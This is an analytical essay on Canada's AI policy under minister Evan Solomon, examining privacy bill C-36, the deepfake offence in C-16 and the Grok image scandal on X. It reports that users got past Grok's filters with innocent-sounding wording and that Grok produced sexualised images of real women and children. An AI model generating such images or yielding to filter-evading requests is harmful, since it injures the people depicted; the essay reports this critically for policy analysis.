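# Evan Solomon on privacy and deepfake laws in place of a general AI act

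## What Solomon proposed after Canada's general AI bill died

Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in May 2025, four months after a bill containing a general AI law died in Parliament. Solomon has declined to revive that law. He relies instead on a new privacy law and on laws against particular harms, including sexual deepfakes. These are realistic images or videos, made or altered by software, that show a real person in a sexual way without consent. Solomon believes these measures can take the place of a general AI act because they will protect Canadians and give them reason to trust AI.

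Solomon worked in the media before entering politics. According to the Empire Club of Canada, a speakers' forum in Toronto, he co-founded *Shift*, a magazine about technology and culture, and later hosted political programmes on CBC and CTV. He was also a senior executive at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy.

### Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Justin Trudeau's government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill contained three acts, according to *Bill C-27*, a Library of Parliament summary by Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022). The first would have replaced the privacy part of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the private-sector privacy law in effect since 2001. The second would have set up a tribunal to impose penalties under the new privacy rules. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act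 (AIDA), would have been the general AI law.

AIDA targeted "high-impact" AI systems but left the criteria for that label to later regulations. Anyone responsible for such a system would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risk that it would cause harm or produce biased output. A briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), also lists duties to keep records and publish a description of the system, and Osman (2026), in *Solomon says new laws will address Canada’s AI trust deficit*, lists monitoring as well. The minister in charge could have ordered an organisation to stop using or offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Charland and colleagues also describe monetary penalties for violations, fines or prison for offences, and an AI and Data Commissioner whom the minister could appoint to help with enforcement.

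These duties would have applied to the developer of any high-impact system, whatever its purpose, before anyone was harmed. A law against a particular harm instead targets that harm or the kind of service that causes it. Much of the dispute over Solomon's approach is about this difference.

C-27 was in committee when Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended the session and killed any government bills that had not passed. By then, industry critics had attacked AIDA as potentially more restrictive than the European Union's AI Act. DLA Piper notes that Canada was left without a broad federal AI law. The bill's death also ended the second attempt at privacy reform, after an earlier privacy bill died when the 2021 election was called. Solomon took up privacy reform and, Osman reports, promised not to reintroduce AIDA.

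### Solomon's position, 2025 to June 2026

In 2025 Solomon talked about AI policy mainly as a matter of trust. "Trust has to be the foundation of Canada's AI strategy," he said in a question-and-answer piece, Innovating Canada's *Securing Canada's Digital Innovation* (2025). He said Canadians needed to know that their data was secure and their privacy protected, and he also mentioned responsibly built systems. That autumn, he told the All In conference on AI that "adoption moves at the speed of trust," according to a magazine profile, Unpublished's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* He answered "Trust first" when the profile's writer asked him in December what to expect from the coming AI strategy.

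A supporter of AIDA could have said the same things, because duties on high-impact systems are also a way of earning trust, so they are not an argument against a general AI law. Solomon disagrees with AIDA's supporters about which laws earn that trust, and the events of June 2026 made his position clear.

The government released its national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June. DLA Piper read it as a signal that Ottawa would address the risks of AI through privacy reform, online safety legislation and sector-specific measures rather than a standalone AI act. Solomon told the technology news site BetaKit that the strategy was about "trust, opportunity, and sovereign control." Most of his answer concerned access (Nichols, 2026, *Q&A*). He compared AI with broadband, public broadcasting, and the pencils and erasers that governments once bought for schools, and said he did not want only early adopters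 to benefit. He also spoke of reducing risks "for everybody" alongside wide use.

On 15 June Solomon tabled his privacy bill. The next day Osman published an interview in which he said that he was "extremely confident" that this bill and three others would protect children, personal information and privacy. The four are:

- Bill C-36, which would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA.
- Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, which extends the criminal offence of sharing intimate images to sexual deepfakes.
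- Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would put safety duties on social media and AI chatbot services.
- An elections bill to ban the use of deepfakes in elections.

Solomon sponsored only C-36; other ministers sponsored the rest, but he cites them as parts of one programme. When he expressed confidence in that plan in June, most of it still had to pass. C-16 has since become law and has mostly been in force since July 2026, while C-36 and C-34 remain proposals.

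### The case for targeted laws

Solomon's reasoning starts with Canada's low adoption of AI. Carney said in early June that Canada ranks near the bottom of countries in AI training, literacy and trust, and that only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses use AI. If specific fears keep people from using it, a government that wants wider use should address those fears with laws that people can recognise as doing so. For example, a parent worried about a faked nude image of a daughter would benefit more from a law that makes such images a crime than from one that requires developers to keep records.

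Osman also cites a Leger poll from the summer of 2025 that gives this argument some support. Majorities of the Canadians surveyed worried about their privacy, a society dependent on AI, their jobs and false information during elections. At the same time, 60 per cent thought that AI would improve efficiency and 44 per cent that it would reduce human error. This fits Solomon's argument, which depends on people seeing a use for AI but distrusting it. C-36 addresses the worry about privacy and the elections bill addresses part of the worry about false information, but none of the four bills' one-line purposes concerns jobs or dependence on AI. The poll also doesn't show that a privacy law would make people more willing to use AI, so that step in the argument remains a plausible prediction.

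His second reason is to limit the burden on companies. He told Osman that the new laws, with a new regulator to enforce them, are a "very comprehensive way to gain trust" that puts no undue burden on companies. Under AIDA, a firm would have had to work out whether its system was high-impact and, if so, document and monitor it, even if the system never hurt anyone. Under targeted laws, a firm that handles no personal information and runs no chatbot or social media service may have little new to do. This matters in a country with few large AI companies and many small ones. However, DLA Piper warns organisations to expect overlapping obligations from the various instruments. A business that falls under several of them could find them harder to follow than a single statute.

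A voluntary code of conduct, which the previous government had encouraged companies to sign, fills some of the gap left by AIDA. Its provisions resemble the bill's but are not binding. In June 2026 it had about 46 signatories, including Cohere, Coveo, IBM and OpenText. Solomon said the code would stay in place to encourage a corporate culture of responsibility. The code draws attention to the issues AIDA covered among firms that might otherwise ignore them, but companies can decline to sign, and the firms that a mandatory rule would target are the most likely to decline.

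Solomon also argues from sovereignty. *Minister Evan Solomon on Canada’s AI strategy, sovereignty, and social media* (Soltys, 2026) quotes him telling the BetaKit podcast, "Either we make the rules here, or we follow someone else's." This is a good reason for a Canadian privacy law, but it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his position because it would be an equally good reason for Canadian rules on AI systems, which he has chosen not to write.

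### The objection that no bill regulates AI systems themselves

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor who directs the AI + Society Initiative at the University of Ottawa, raised the main general objection the day after C-36 appeared. He told Osman that the bills were "a good foundation" but that the federal government had not yet explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves. Critics of the AI for All strategy had already complained that it contained few measures to prevent harms.

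Martin-Bariteau also complained about the delay. The government would need at least 18 months after C-34 passed to create the new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada (the Commission), and until then nobody could enforce the rules that depend on it. He thinks that a "wild west" is what makes people distrust AI and the digital economy. On that view, the delay works against Solomon's own aim of building trust, because laws without an enforcer will not do much for it. AIDA would also have been slow, given how much it left to later regulations, so this complaint is more a criticism of the present plan than an argument for the old one.

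The first complaint is harder to answer, though people sometimes overstate it. Canadian law does apply to AI. DLA Piper points out that the privacy bill's rules on the purposes for which firms may use personal information, and on disclosing automated decision systems (software that makes, or helps people make, decisions or predictions about individuals), would apply directly to AI. C-34 would explicitly cover chatbots. But nothing replaces AIDA's general duty to assess, document and monitor a system because of the harm it could do. The privacy rules would cover a system that sorts job applicants because it uses their data, but a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software might use no personal data.

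Solomon came closest to a reply in Vancouver on 10 November 2026, when Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*, asked him about safeguards. Solomon said that plenty of AI is already used under regulation. A company cannot develop a medical device with AI in it "and just release it," he said, because the device still needs approval. Regulators who know medicine are probably better judges of a diagnostic tool than a general AI office would be. But this approach works only for products that a regulator must already approve before release, and Canada has no such regulator for general-purpose AI models. Solomon nearly conceded this in the same answer. He called developments in the most capable models "a real concern" and described the alignment problem, in which a system "goes rogue" and does something its makers did not expect.

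### Frontier AI and the technology stability board

Solomon's first approach to frontier models was to talk with the companies that build them. According to the Senate of Canada's record, a senator asked him whether Canada could join Glasswing, a programme run by the AI company Anthropic, to test the country's cybersecurity. Solomon replied that he had met the company's senior leadership that morning to discuss Glasswing, its Mythos model, safety protocols and child protection. He had raised similar questions with OpenAI. Such meetings may get results, but they depend on the companies' goodwill.

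On 17 June 2026, two days after Solomon tabled C-36, the G7 leaders met the heads of several AI companies. Hemmadi (2026) reports, citing an OpenAI executive, that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum where countries could set common standards, and that Carney, a former central banker, compared it to the Financial Stability Board. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for risks to the world's financial system.

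A researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all." CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026) reports that Solomon responded on 9 September that such warnings were not new and that both regulatory and technical solutions existed. As regulatory solutions, he pointed to privacy legislation and the new regulator. This was an odd answer, since a right to have one's data deleted has little bearing on the danger the researcher described.

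Two weeks later, Solomon had spoken with G20 and then G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On the day of the G7 talks, 22 September, Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries signed a statement at the United Nations that called for stronger oversight. They urged states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). US President Donald Trump told the same assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Because so many of the leading developers are in the United States, a board without US participation would have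 trouble getting models to test.

The next day Solomon said Canada was working with partners to set up "regulation on AI safety and reliability." The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed chatbot rules, and to $150 million for the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer trying to build a safer kind of AI. (Jäger describes the $150 million as a joint investment by Canada and Germany.) On 13 October, while Solomon was visiting London, Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

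He gave his fullest account to Jäger in Vancouver in November, describing a domestic and an international response. The domestic response began with the legislation he had tabled and a regulator that would "have teeth to hold big tech accountable." It also included another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which he said looks at model testing, evaluation, release and incident reporting. Internationally, he proposed a Technology Stability Board where countries could cooperate on the same four subjects. On 3 December he told reporters at a cybersecurity conference that the world needed such a board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

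Over these months, Solomon's tone about frontier AI changed much more than his view of Canadian law. He now speaks of regulating AI for safety, which is roughly what AIDA's defenders wanted, but he assigns that task to an international body and still offers the same bills at home. His international plan may soon depend on domestic law. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members; it agrees on standards that each country puts into effect through its own laws and regulators. If a technology board that worked the same way recommended that no company release a certain kind of model without testing, Canada would need a legal way to hold developers to it. AIDA's power to order a dangerous system out of use might have served that purpose, and Solomon has not said what would replace it.

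## The privacy bill, C-36

Solomon's own bill, C-36, comes closest of the four to covering AI across the economy. *Bill C-36* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The law firm Fasken (2026) finds that this act keeps the structure and much of the content of the privacy act in Bill C-27 but gives enforcement to a new regulator.

The new act would bind organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity, whether or not they use AI. Personal information would include what a firm infers about someone, so a model's prediction that a customer is pregnant or short of money would have the same protection as the customer's address. The act would not cover federal departments because they fall under the separate Privacy Act, so C-36 would give people no rights against a department that used AI to sort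 their benefit claims.

### Automated decisions

C-36 defines an automated decision system as "any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers." It lists techniques ranging from fixed rules and regression to neural networks, so a simple credit scorecard counts as well as a large model. If the definition left out "assists" and covered only software that decides alone, a firm could avoid it by having a clerk approve each result.

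Firms would have to publish a general account of how they use such systems to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. They would also have to explain any such result to the person affected, on request. If a bank's software recommended against a mortgage, for example, the applicant could write to the bank, which would have 30 days to reply and could usually extend that by up to 30 more. The bank would have to explain the type of personal information used, its source, and the reasons or main factors behind the result. The applicant could also send written objections to an employee able to review the result.

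This would help an applicant whose file contained someone else's debt, but it would do less about a system that is unfair overall. A woman who learns that her job history counted against her cannot tell whether the software treats men with the same history better, and C-36 imposes no general duty to test a system for bias before using it. AIDA would have required measures against biased output in high-impact systems. C-36 also leaves "similarly significant effect" undefined. A refused mortgage surely qualifies, but a higher insurance quote is debatable.

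The duty to explain also has a weaker sanction than much of the act. C-36 lists the provisions whose breach can lead to a monetary penalty, and the list includes the duty to publish a general account but not the section that contains the duty to explain. A bank would face no monetary penalty for first refusing to explain a decision. The Commission could order it to explain, and the bank could face prosecution if it knowingly defied the order. This gap is odd because the Government of Canada (2026) presents more transparency around automated decisions as one of the bill's main benefits.

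### Using data without consent

C-36 requires consent by default but has a long list of exceptions. Under the "legitimate interest" exception, a firm could collect, use or disclose personal information without a person's knowledge or consent if its interest in an activity outweighed any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on that person. The firm's purpose could not be to influence that person's behaviour or decisions, and a reasonable person would have to expect the activity. Before starting, the firm would have to describe its interest, carry out a privacy impact assessment and take reasonable measures to reduce the harms it identified.

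That assessment is the closest equivalent in C-36 to AIDA's duty to assess and reduce risk. But a firm would need one only if it relied on this exception or sent personal information outside Canada. A firm that obtained consent for the same activity and kept the information in Canada could skip it. The firm would also do the weighing itself and show the result to the regulator only on request. If it got the balance wrong, it would be breaking the consent rule and could face a penalty, but only after the fact.

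Another exception may matter more for training AI models. A firm could use personal information for its own research, analysis and development without consent or an impact assessment if it first de-identified the information. De-identifying information means altering it so that nobody can identify a person directly, although some risk of identification remains. A retailer could probably use this exception to train a model on customers' purchase histories, subject to the act's general rule that purposes must be appropriate. Customers could not then require the retailer to delete the de-identified data. The government defends this exception by arguing that clear rules on de-identification will help firms develop new products.

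C-36 classes information about anyone under 18 as sensitive, so firms would have to secure it more strongly, would find it harder to rely on implied consent, and would have to publish how long they keep it. Parents could exercise a child's rights unless the child wanted to do so and was capable of it. However, the bill does not prohibit any particular use of children's data, such as building a profile of a child or training a model on children's messages. Children's protection would therefore depend largely on how strictly the regulator applied the general tests.

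### Surveillance pricing

The government also expects the bill to address surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses data about a customer to set their price. For example, a travel site might charge more to someone whose searches suggest an urgent trip. C-36 has no clause on pricing, although The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reported that the bill contained new restrictions on this practice but that the details were missing.

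A regulator would have to apply the general rules instead. Even with a customer's consent, a firm may use data only for purposes and in ways that a reasonable person would find appropriate. The regulator would consider, among other things, how sensitive the information is, whether the business need is legitimate, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits. A seller probably could not rely on the legitimate interest exception, because a personalized price is usually meant to influence what the customer does.

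Solomon has been cautious about banning surveillance pricing. Caution is reasonable because a ban drafted too broadly could also prohibit student fares and loyalty discounts, which depend on facts about the customer too. But in its background document, the government promises only to address "inappropriate" surveillance pricing, which implies that some of it is acceptable. Retailers and shoppers would not know which kinds were allowed until the regulator issued guidance or decided its first cases.

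### The deletion right as a remedy for deepfakes

Solomon has presented the bill's deletion right as a way to deal with deepfakes. On a written request, an organisation would have to delete a person's information, or irreversibly anonymise it, if any of these applied:

- The organisation broke the act in collecting, using or disclosing the information.
- The person has withdrawn consent.
- The organisation no longer needs the information to provide a product or service that the person requested.

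If a person asked an organisation to delete information because they had withdrawn consent or it wasn't needed, the organisation could refuse on several grounds, including that deletion would hurt it more than keeping the information would hurt the person. It could not use those grounds if it had broken the act. That helps the victim of a deepfake, who never consented and can argue that the company had no right to handle the image. A fake nude of a recognisable woman is very likely "information about an identifiable individual," even though what it shows is false.

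The harder problem is finding someone the deletion right applies to. A 16-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate and sends it to his friends, for example, is not engaged in commercial activity, and the act exempts individuals who handle information solely for personal or domestic purposes. The classmate would have no deletion right against him or his friends. She would have a much better claim against the company whose app made the image, because it used her photograph commercially without her consent. But that company may be abroad or hard to trace, and wiping its servers would not remove the copies on the friends' phones.

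Her most useful target would be a social media service on which the image was spreading, but it is unclear whether the right would apply there. It covers only information under an organisation's control, and C-36 assigns control to the organisation that decides to collect the information and determines the purposes for which it is collected, used or disclosed. A platform could argue that the user who posted the image made those decisions. The victim could answer that the platform chooses to collect whatever its users post and uses it to attract viewers and sell advertising. I suspect a court would have to settle this. Organisations that handle information solely for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes are exempt, which could protect some satire.

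The process could also be slow. C-36 requires deletion "as soon as feasible", with no fixed deadline. If the company refused, the victim would have to complain to the regulator and wait for an investigation. In an urgent case the regulator could propose an interim order, but the company would first have at least ten days to respond. A company that did delete the image would have to pass the request on to its service providers, but not to everyone else who had received a copy. Solomon's claim is therefore right about some companies, but not about the private individuals who make and share these images, against whom the offence in C-16 matters more.

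### Penalties

C-36 would let the new regulator impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of a firm's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. That limit covers all the breaches found in one investigation. For the worst offences, a court could fine a convicted firm up to $25 million or 5 per cent, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the limit for the regulator's penalty only when a firm's revenue exceeds about $333 million, and for a court fine only when it exceeds $500 million.

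| | Firm with revenue of $40 million | Firm with revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of revenue | $1.2 million | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1.5 billion |
| 5% of revenue | $2 million | $2.5 billion |
| Maximum fine | $25 million | $2.5 billion |

A penalty could take a quarter of the smaller firm's annual revenue and 3 per cent of the larger firm's. But the regulator would have to consider a firm's ability to pay, and it could not penalise a firm that had exercised due diligence to prevent the breach.

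The larger fines cover a fairly narrow set of acts. They apply to a firm that knowingly fails to report a serious data breach, re-identifies people without authority, punishes a whistleblower or defies an order the Commission made after a review. They also apply to a firm that obstructs an investigation. A firm that trained a model on personal information without a valid ground would normally face only the lower maximum fine. People who suffered a loss could sue for damages, but generally only after the regulator or a court had found against the firm.

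### From the Privacy Commissioner to the Commission

These powers would be much stronger than those of the present regulator, the Privacy Commissioner, who acts largely as an ombudsman and cannot order a company to comply with PIPEDA, according to the law firm Blakes. C-36 would give the new powers to the Commission, which C-34 would create to oversee social media and chatbots, rather than to the Privacy Commissioner. The Privacy Commissioner would keep responsibility only for the Privacy Act.

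The cabinet would appoint the Commission's five full-time members and designate one of them, other than the chair, as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. The Commissioner would investigate complaints and propose penalties and orders. A company or complainant who disagreed could ask the Commission for a review and then appeal to the Federal Court. The Commissioner could not hear the review.

This transfer has drawn more criticism than anything else in the bill. In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, calls it a serious loss of independence. He points out that both houses of Parliament confirm the Privacy Commissioner, who reports to them directly, whereas the cabinet would choose the replacement. He knows of no comparable democracy where the same body regulates both private-sector privacy and online harms. The United Kingdom, for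 example, has the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and Ofcom for online safety. He also asks whether the change could endanger the European Union's finding that Canada protects data adequately, which requires an independent regulator. That risk is probably smaller than the others, because EU law allows governments to appoint data protection regulators, but the EU would still want to see that the new regulator was independent in practice.

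David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, called the transfer unnecessarily risky on Geist's podcast. A lawyer's blog, privacylawyer.ca (2026), complains that the bill completely sidelines the Privacy Commissioner. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* welcomes the bill's stronger consent and deletion rights but asks people to press their MPs to keep enforcement with the Privacy Commissioner. It says the Commission would report directly to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment.

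OpenMedia overstates the minister's control, at least under C-36. The bill lets the cabinet decide which minister is responsible for the act, and the cabinet could remove the Commission's members only for cause. But critics have some grounds for worry, because the Commission would have to consult the minister when it wrote its guidance on enforcement, including on penalties and on when to open a case. It would also have to consider the importance of economic growth, competition and innovation. A regulator could do both and still be tough on companies, but the Privacy Commissioner would be better placed to resist a government that wanted leniency.

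The government replies that privacy and online safety overlap. In its background document, it argues that a single body would apply the two laws more coherently and could draw on its members' varied expertise, citing age checks, synthetic content and children's safety as examples. This is a reasonable argument for deepfakes, where the same image can be both a breach of privacy and harmful content, and a victim would benefit from having one place to complain. It is much weaker for the rest of privacy law, which, as Geist notes, also governs banks, airlines, insurers and retailers in matters unrelated to social media. Australia's two regulators handle the overlap through an agreement to coordinate, signed in April 2026.

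Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner who would lose the powers, was more restrained. His *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), issued the day Solomon tabled the bill, calls it a "pivotal step." Dufresne welcomed the bill's recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, its attention to children's best interests, its privacy impact assessments and its stronger enforcement powers. He noted the transfer without endorsing or opposing it, and said he would give Parliament his views and recommendations later.

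### The objection that C-36 hardly constrains AI

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association criticised the bill's broad exceptions and thought it did not go far enough on documented AI harms, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026). The association also complains that the bill restates rights Canadians already have.

The complaint about existing rights is partly fair. PIPEDA already lets people see and correct their information and withdraw their consent, and it limits firms to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. But the right to an explanation of an automated decision would be new, and binding orders and large penalties would strengthen the existing rights.

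The association's argument about AI is stronger. C-36 regulates the personal information that goes into a system and, for some decisions, what a firm must tell the people affected. It sets no standard for the system's accuracy, fairness or safety, so a company could obtain valid consent, publish its account, answer every request for an explanation and still run a poor system.

### When C-36 could take effect

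As of late August 2026, C-36 had completed only first reading, when a bill is introduced, and second reading debate had not begun, according to Parliament of Canada's official record of the bill, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected Parliament to decide the bill's fate in the autumn session.

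Even if C-36 passes, the new privacy act cannot come into force until C-34 creates the Commission. If C-34 failed, the privacy act apparently could not start unless Parliament amended it. Fasken observes that tying privacy reform to AIDA slowed C-27. Solomon has now separated privacy from a general AI law, but his privacy reform still depends on C-34, a large social media bill.

Even if C-34 passed at the end of 2026, the Commission would take at least 18 months to set up and could not start before mid-2028. The cabinet would also have to make regulations on matters such as how firms carry out privacy impact assessments. Geist (2026) counts seven steps and expects no substantive privacy reforms until 2030 or later. He blames much of the delay on the decision to create a new regulator. The Privacy Commissioner's office already has investigators who know the field and could probably have taken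 on the new powers sooner. In the meantime, PIPEDA stays in force, and a person whose mortgage application fails because of a bank's software can complain only to the Privacy Commissioner, who cannot order the bank to comply.

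## The criminal law on sexual deepfakes, C-16

Justice Minister Sean Fraser led Bill C-16, which Solomon cited as part of his own approach to AI. The government introduced the bill in December 2025, and the parliamentary records site openparliament.ca shows Fraser presenting it to the House of Commons justice committee. It received royal assent on 18 June 2026, and most of it came into force on 18 July, so unlike C-36 it already protects people. Most of the act concerns other matters, such as violence between partners, sentencing and court delays. A few clauses address deepfakes by amending section 162.1 of the Criminal Code.

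### Why the old offence missed deepfakes

Parliament created the offence in section 162.1 after intimate images of two young women, Rehtaeh Parsons and Amanda Todd, spread online and both women killed themselves. Since March 2015 it has been a crime to share an intimate image of someone while knowing that the person did not consent, or being reckless about whether they did. The old definition of an intimate image covered only a "visual recording of a person" who was nude, exposing certain parts of the body or engaged in explicit sexual activity. It also required that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, both at the time of the recording and when the accused shared it.

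A deepfake fits this definition badly, because no camera recorded the scene. The government takes the position, in the Department of Justice Canada background document *Protecting Victims Act*, that the old offence did not apply to sexual deepfakes. Some lawyers thought judges could extend it to cover them. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, argued that it made little sense to let a man escape the law by doctoring a picture of his partner before posting it. The Ontario Court of Appeal had already read "visual recording" broadly enough to include a FaceTime call.

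However, an Ontario judge rejected that reading for altered images in 2025, as did a Nova Scotia judge in March 2026. In the Nova Scotia case, *R v MSK*, a man used AI software to make women he had known in high school appear naked in photographs from social media, and sent out the results. Judge Bronwyn Duffy of the Provincial Court accepted that the women could reasonably expect privacy, even though they had posted the original photographs themselves. But according to Marck's legal commentary, *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes*, she found that the images were not visual recordings. She refused to "force-feed" deepfakes into "incompatible legislation" and called on Parliament to revise it.

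The gap in the law was narrower than the political debate suggested. The man in the Nova Scotia case had already pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture. Sexual deepfakes of children were also illegal under the separate offence of child sexual abuse material, which covers any "visual representation", and courts had sentenced people under it for making deepfakes. A boy who made a fake nude of a 16-year-old classmate was probably committing a crime long before C-16. The new law matters most when the victim is an adult and the person who shares the image does nothing else illegal.

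### What C-16 changed

The Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) adds a second kind of intimate image to section 162.1. This kind is a visual representation, made by any electronic or mechanical means, that shows an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. It must also be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person." The prosecution does not have to prove an expectation of privacy for this kind of image, so it does not help the accused that the victim's original photograph was public.

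C-16 also makes it a crime to threaten to share an intimate image, real or fake, if the person means to intimidate or to be taken seriously. Extortion was already illegal, but it requires a demand. A man who tells his former girlfriend that her office will see a fake nude of her now commits an offence even if he asks for nothing.

The maximum prison sentence for sharing an image rose from five years to ten, and the same maximum applies to threats. The higher maximum probably matters less than the wider definition, because several of the people police have charged over deepfakes are under 18, and young offenders generally face much lighter sentences than the adult maximum.

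### Grok and the images on X

The bill was only a few weeks old when people on Elon Musk's social network X began using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The fullest account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Since the spring of 2025, users had been able to ask the @Grok account to edit a picture, and the result appeared in the same public thread. On 23 and 24 December, Grok's developer, xAI, added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users soon found innocent-sounding words that got their requests past the filters. By 28 December, the @Grok account had posted an apology for an image of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

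The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images worldwide between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Privacy Commissioner took no position on the number. X told him that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That figure excludes posts that users in Canada did not report and posts that X did not find to break its rules.

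Solomon responded in early January with a post on X. "Deepfake sexual abuse is violence," he wrote, and he promised to amend the Criminal Code and hold abusers accountable. He presented C-16, a bill he did not sponsor, as the way to do this. He also said that Canada was not considering a ban on X. CFJC Today's *Federal bill criminalizing sexual deepfakes wouldn’t cover X images* (2026) reports that Fraser's spokesperson referred journalists' questions about deepfakes and the bill to Solomon's office.

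The bill was a poor response to the images Grok was producing on X. Its original wording covered people shown nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity, but many of the images showed women in see-through bikinis. Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, said the bill would not address most of the adult content made with Grok. Rosel Kim, a lawyer at the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, agreed that it might miss many of the images and called for a response that went beyond criminal law.

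The bill also put no general duty on platforms to prevent such images, which internet lawyer Maanit Zemel criticized in The Wire Report's *Bill C-16 won’t hold platforms accountable for online harms, lawyer says*. Kim and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection wanted an online regulator like the one in the Online Harms Act, a 2024 bill that never passed. Prosecutors could in principle charge a company under section 162.1, but they would have to prove that it knowingly shared an image and either knew the person had not consented or disregarded that risk. This is much easier to prove against the user who asked for the image.

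Later events support the critics. On 8 January xAI limited the @Grok image tool to paying subscribers and blocked requests for sexualised images of identifiable people. The research group AI Forensics had found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from late December. By mid-January the share had fallen to close to 10 per cent, a drop that police could not have achieved by charging users one at a time.

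### The Privacy Commissioner's findings

The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened an investigation into X Corp. and xAI on 15 January and reported on 11 June. He found that both companies had broken PIPEDA, because they had no valid consent to use people's photographs in this way and because no reasonable person would consider the purpose appropriate. The companies replied that users were responsible for what they made, and that users' purposes were "personal" and "artistic." Dufresne rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

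That reasoning could be a useful precedent for victims who want to use the deletion right in C-36. Dufresne found that a deepfake is the personal information of the person it appears to show. He also held the companies accountable for images their users requested. C-36 has its own test of who controls information, so a court could still decide differently.

He also criticised how the companies had prepared. Before the scandal, xAI had assessed Grok's effect on privacy and rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It had not assessed the @Grok account separately, even though that account posted its images in public. This weakens the case that a duty to assess risks, whether in AIDA or in C-36, would have prevented the episode. Such a duty does little if a company can choose the rating that suits it and nobody checks the assessment before launch.

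Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to independent yearly audits and quarterly reports. They said their changes had cut violations by about half. Dufresne answered that the original number of violations was unknown. He concluded that the complaints were well-founded and unresolved.

The Privacy Commissioner could not compel the companies to do more, and in a news release he used the case to call for the power to make orders and impose penalties (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). The case is good evidence for Solomon's view that Canada needs a stronger privacy law, because the existing law already prohibited what the companies did and lacked only an effective sanction. It is also some evidence that AIDA's power to order a system out of use would have been useful, though that power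 would have applied only if later regulations had classed an image generator as high-impact.

### The amendments of May 2026

The justice committee changed the bill in response to the criticism over Grok. According to paNOW's *MPs amend bill criminalizing sexual deepfakes to include ‘nearly nude’ images* (2026), Conservative MP Andrew Lawton proposed the main amendments, which added "nearly nude" images, a reference to AI software, a 48-hour removal deadline and a higher maximum sentence for images that depict sexual assault. The enacted law keeps all four in some form, but two do less than the summaries suggest.

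The words "nearly nude" are the most useful change. Rhéal Fortin, a Bloc Québécois MP, made the fair objection that the bill did not define them. A civil tribunal in British Columbia has interpreted the same words in that province's law on intimate images. Marck reports that it considered both the clothing and the context. A picture of a woman in underwear counted, even though the underwear was no more revealing than many swimsuits, because the picture plainly showed a private, sexualised moment. On that approach, a see-through bikini would probably qualify, but an ordinary bikini added to a holiday photograph might not. Criminal courts must also resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused.

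The committee rejected a broader amendment from Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party. She wanted the offence to include images that sexualise or humiliate women and children without showing them fully nude, such as images that show them covered in blood or bruises. The offence still does not cover such an image of a clothed woman.

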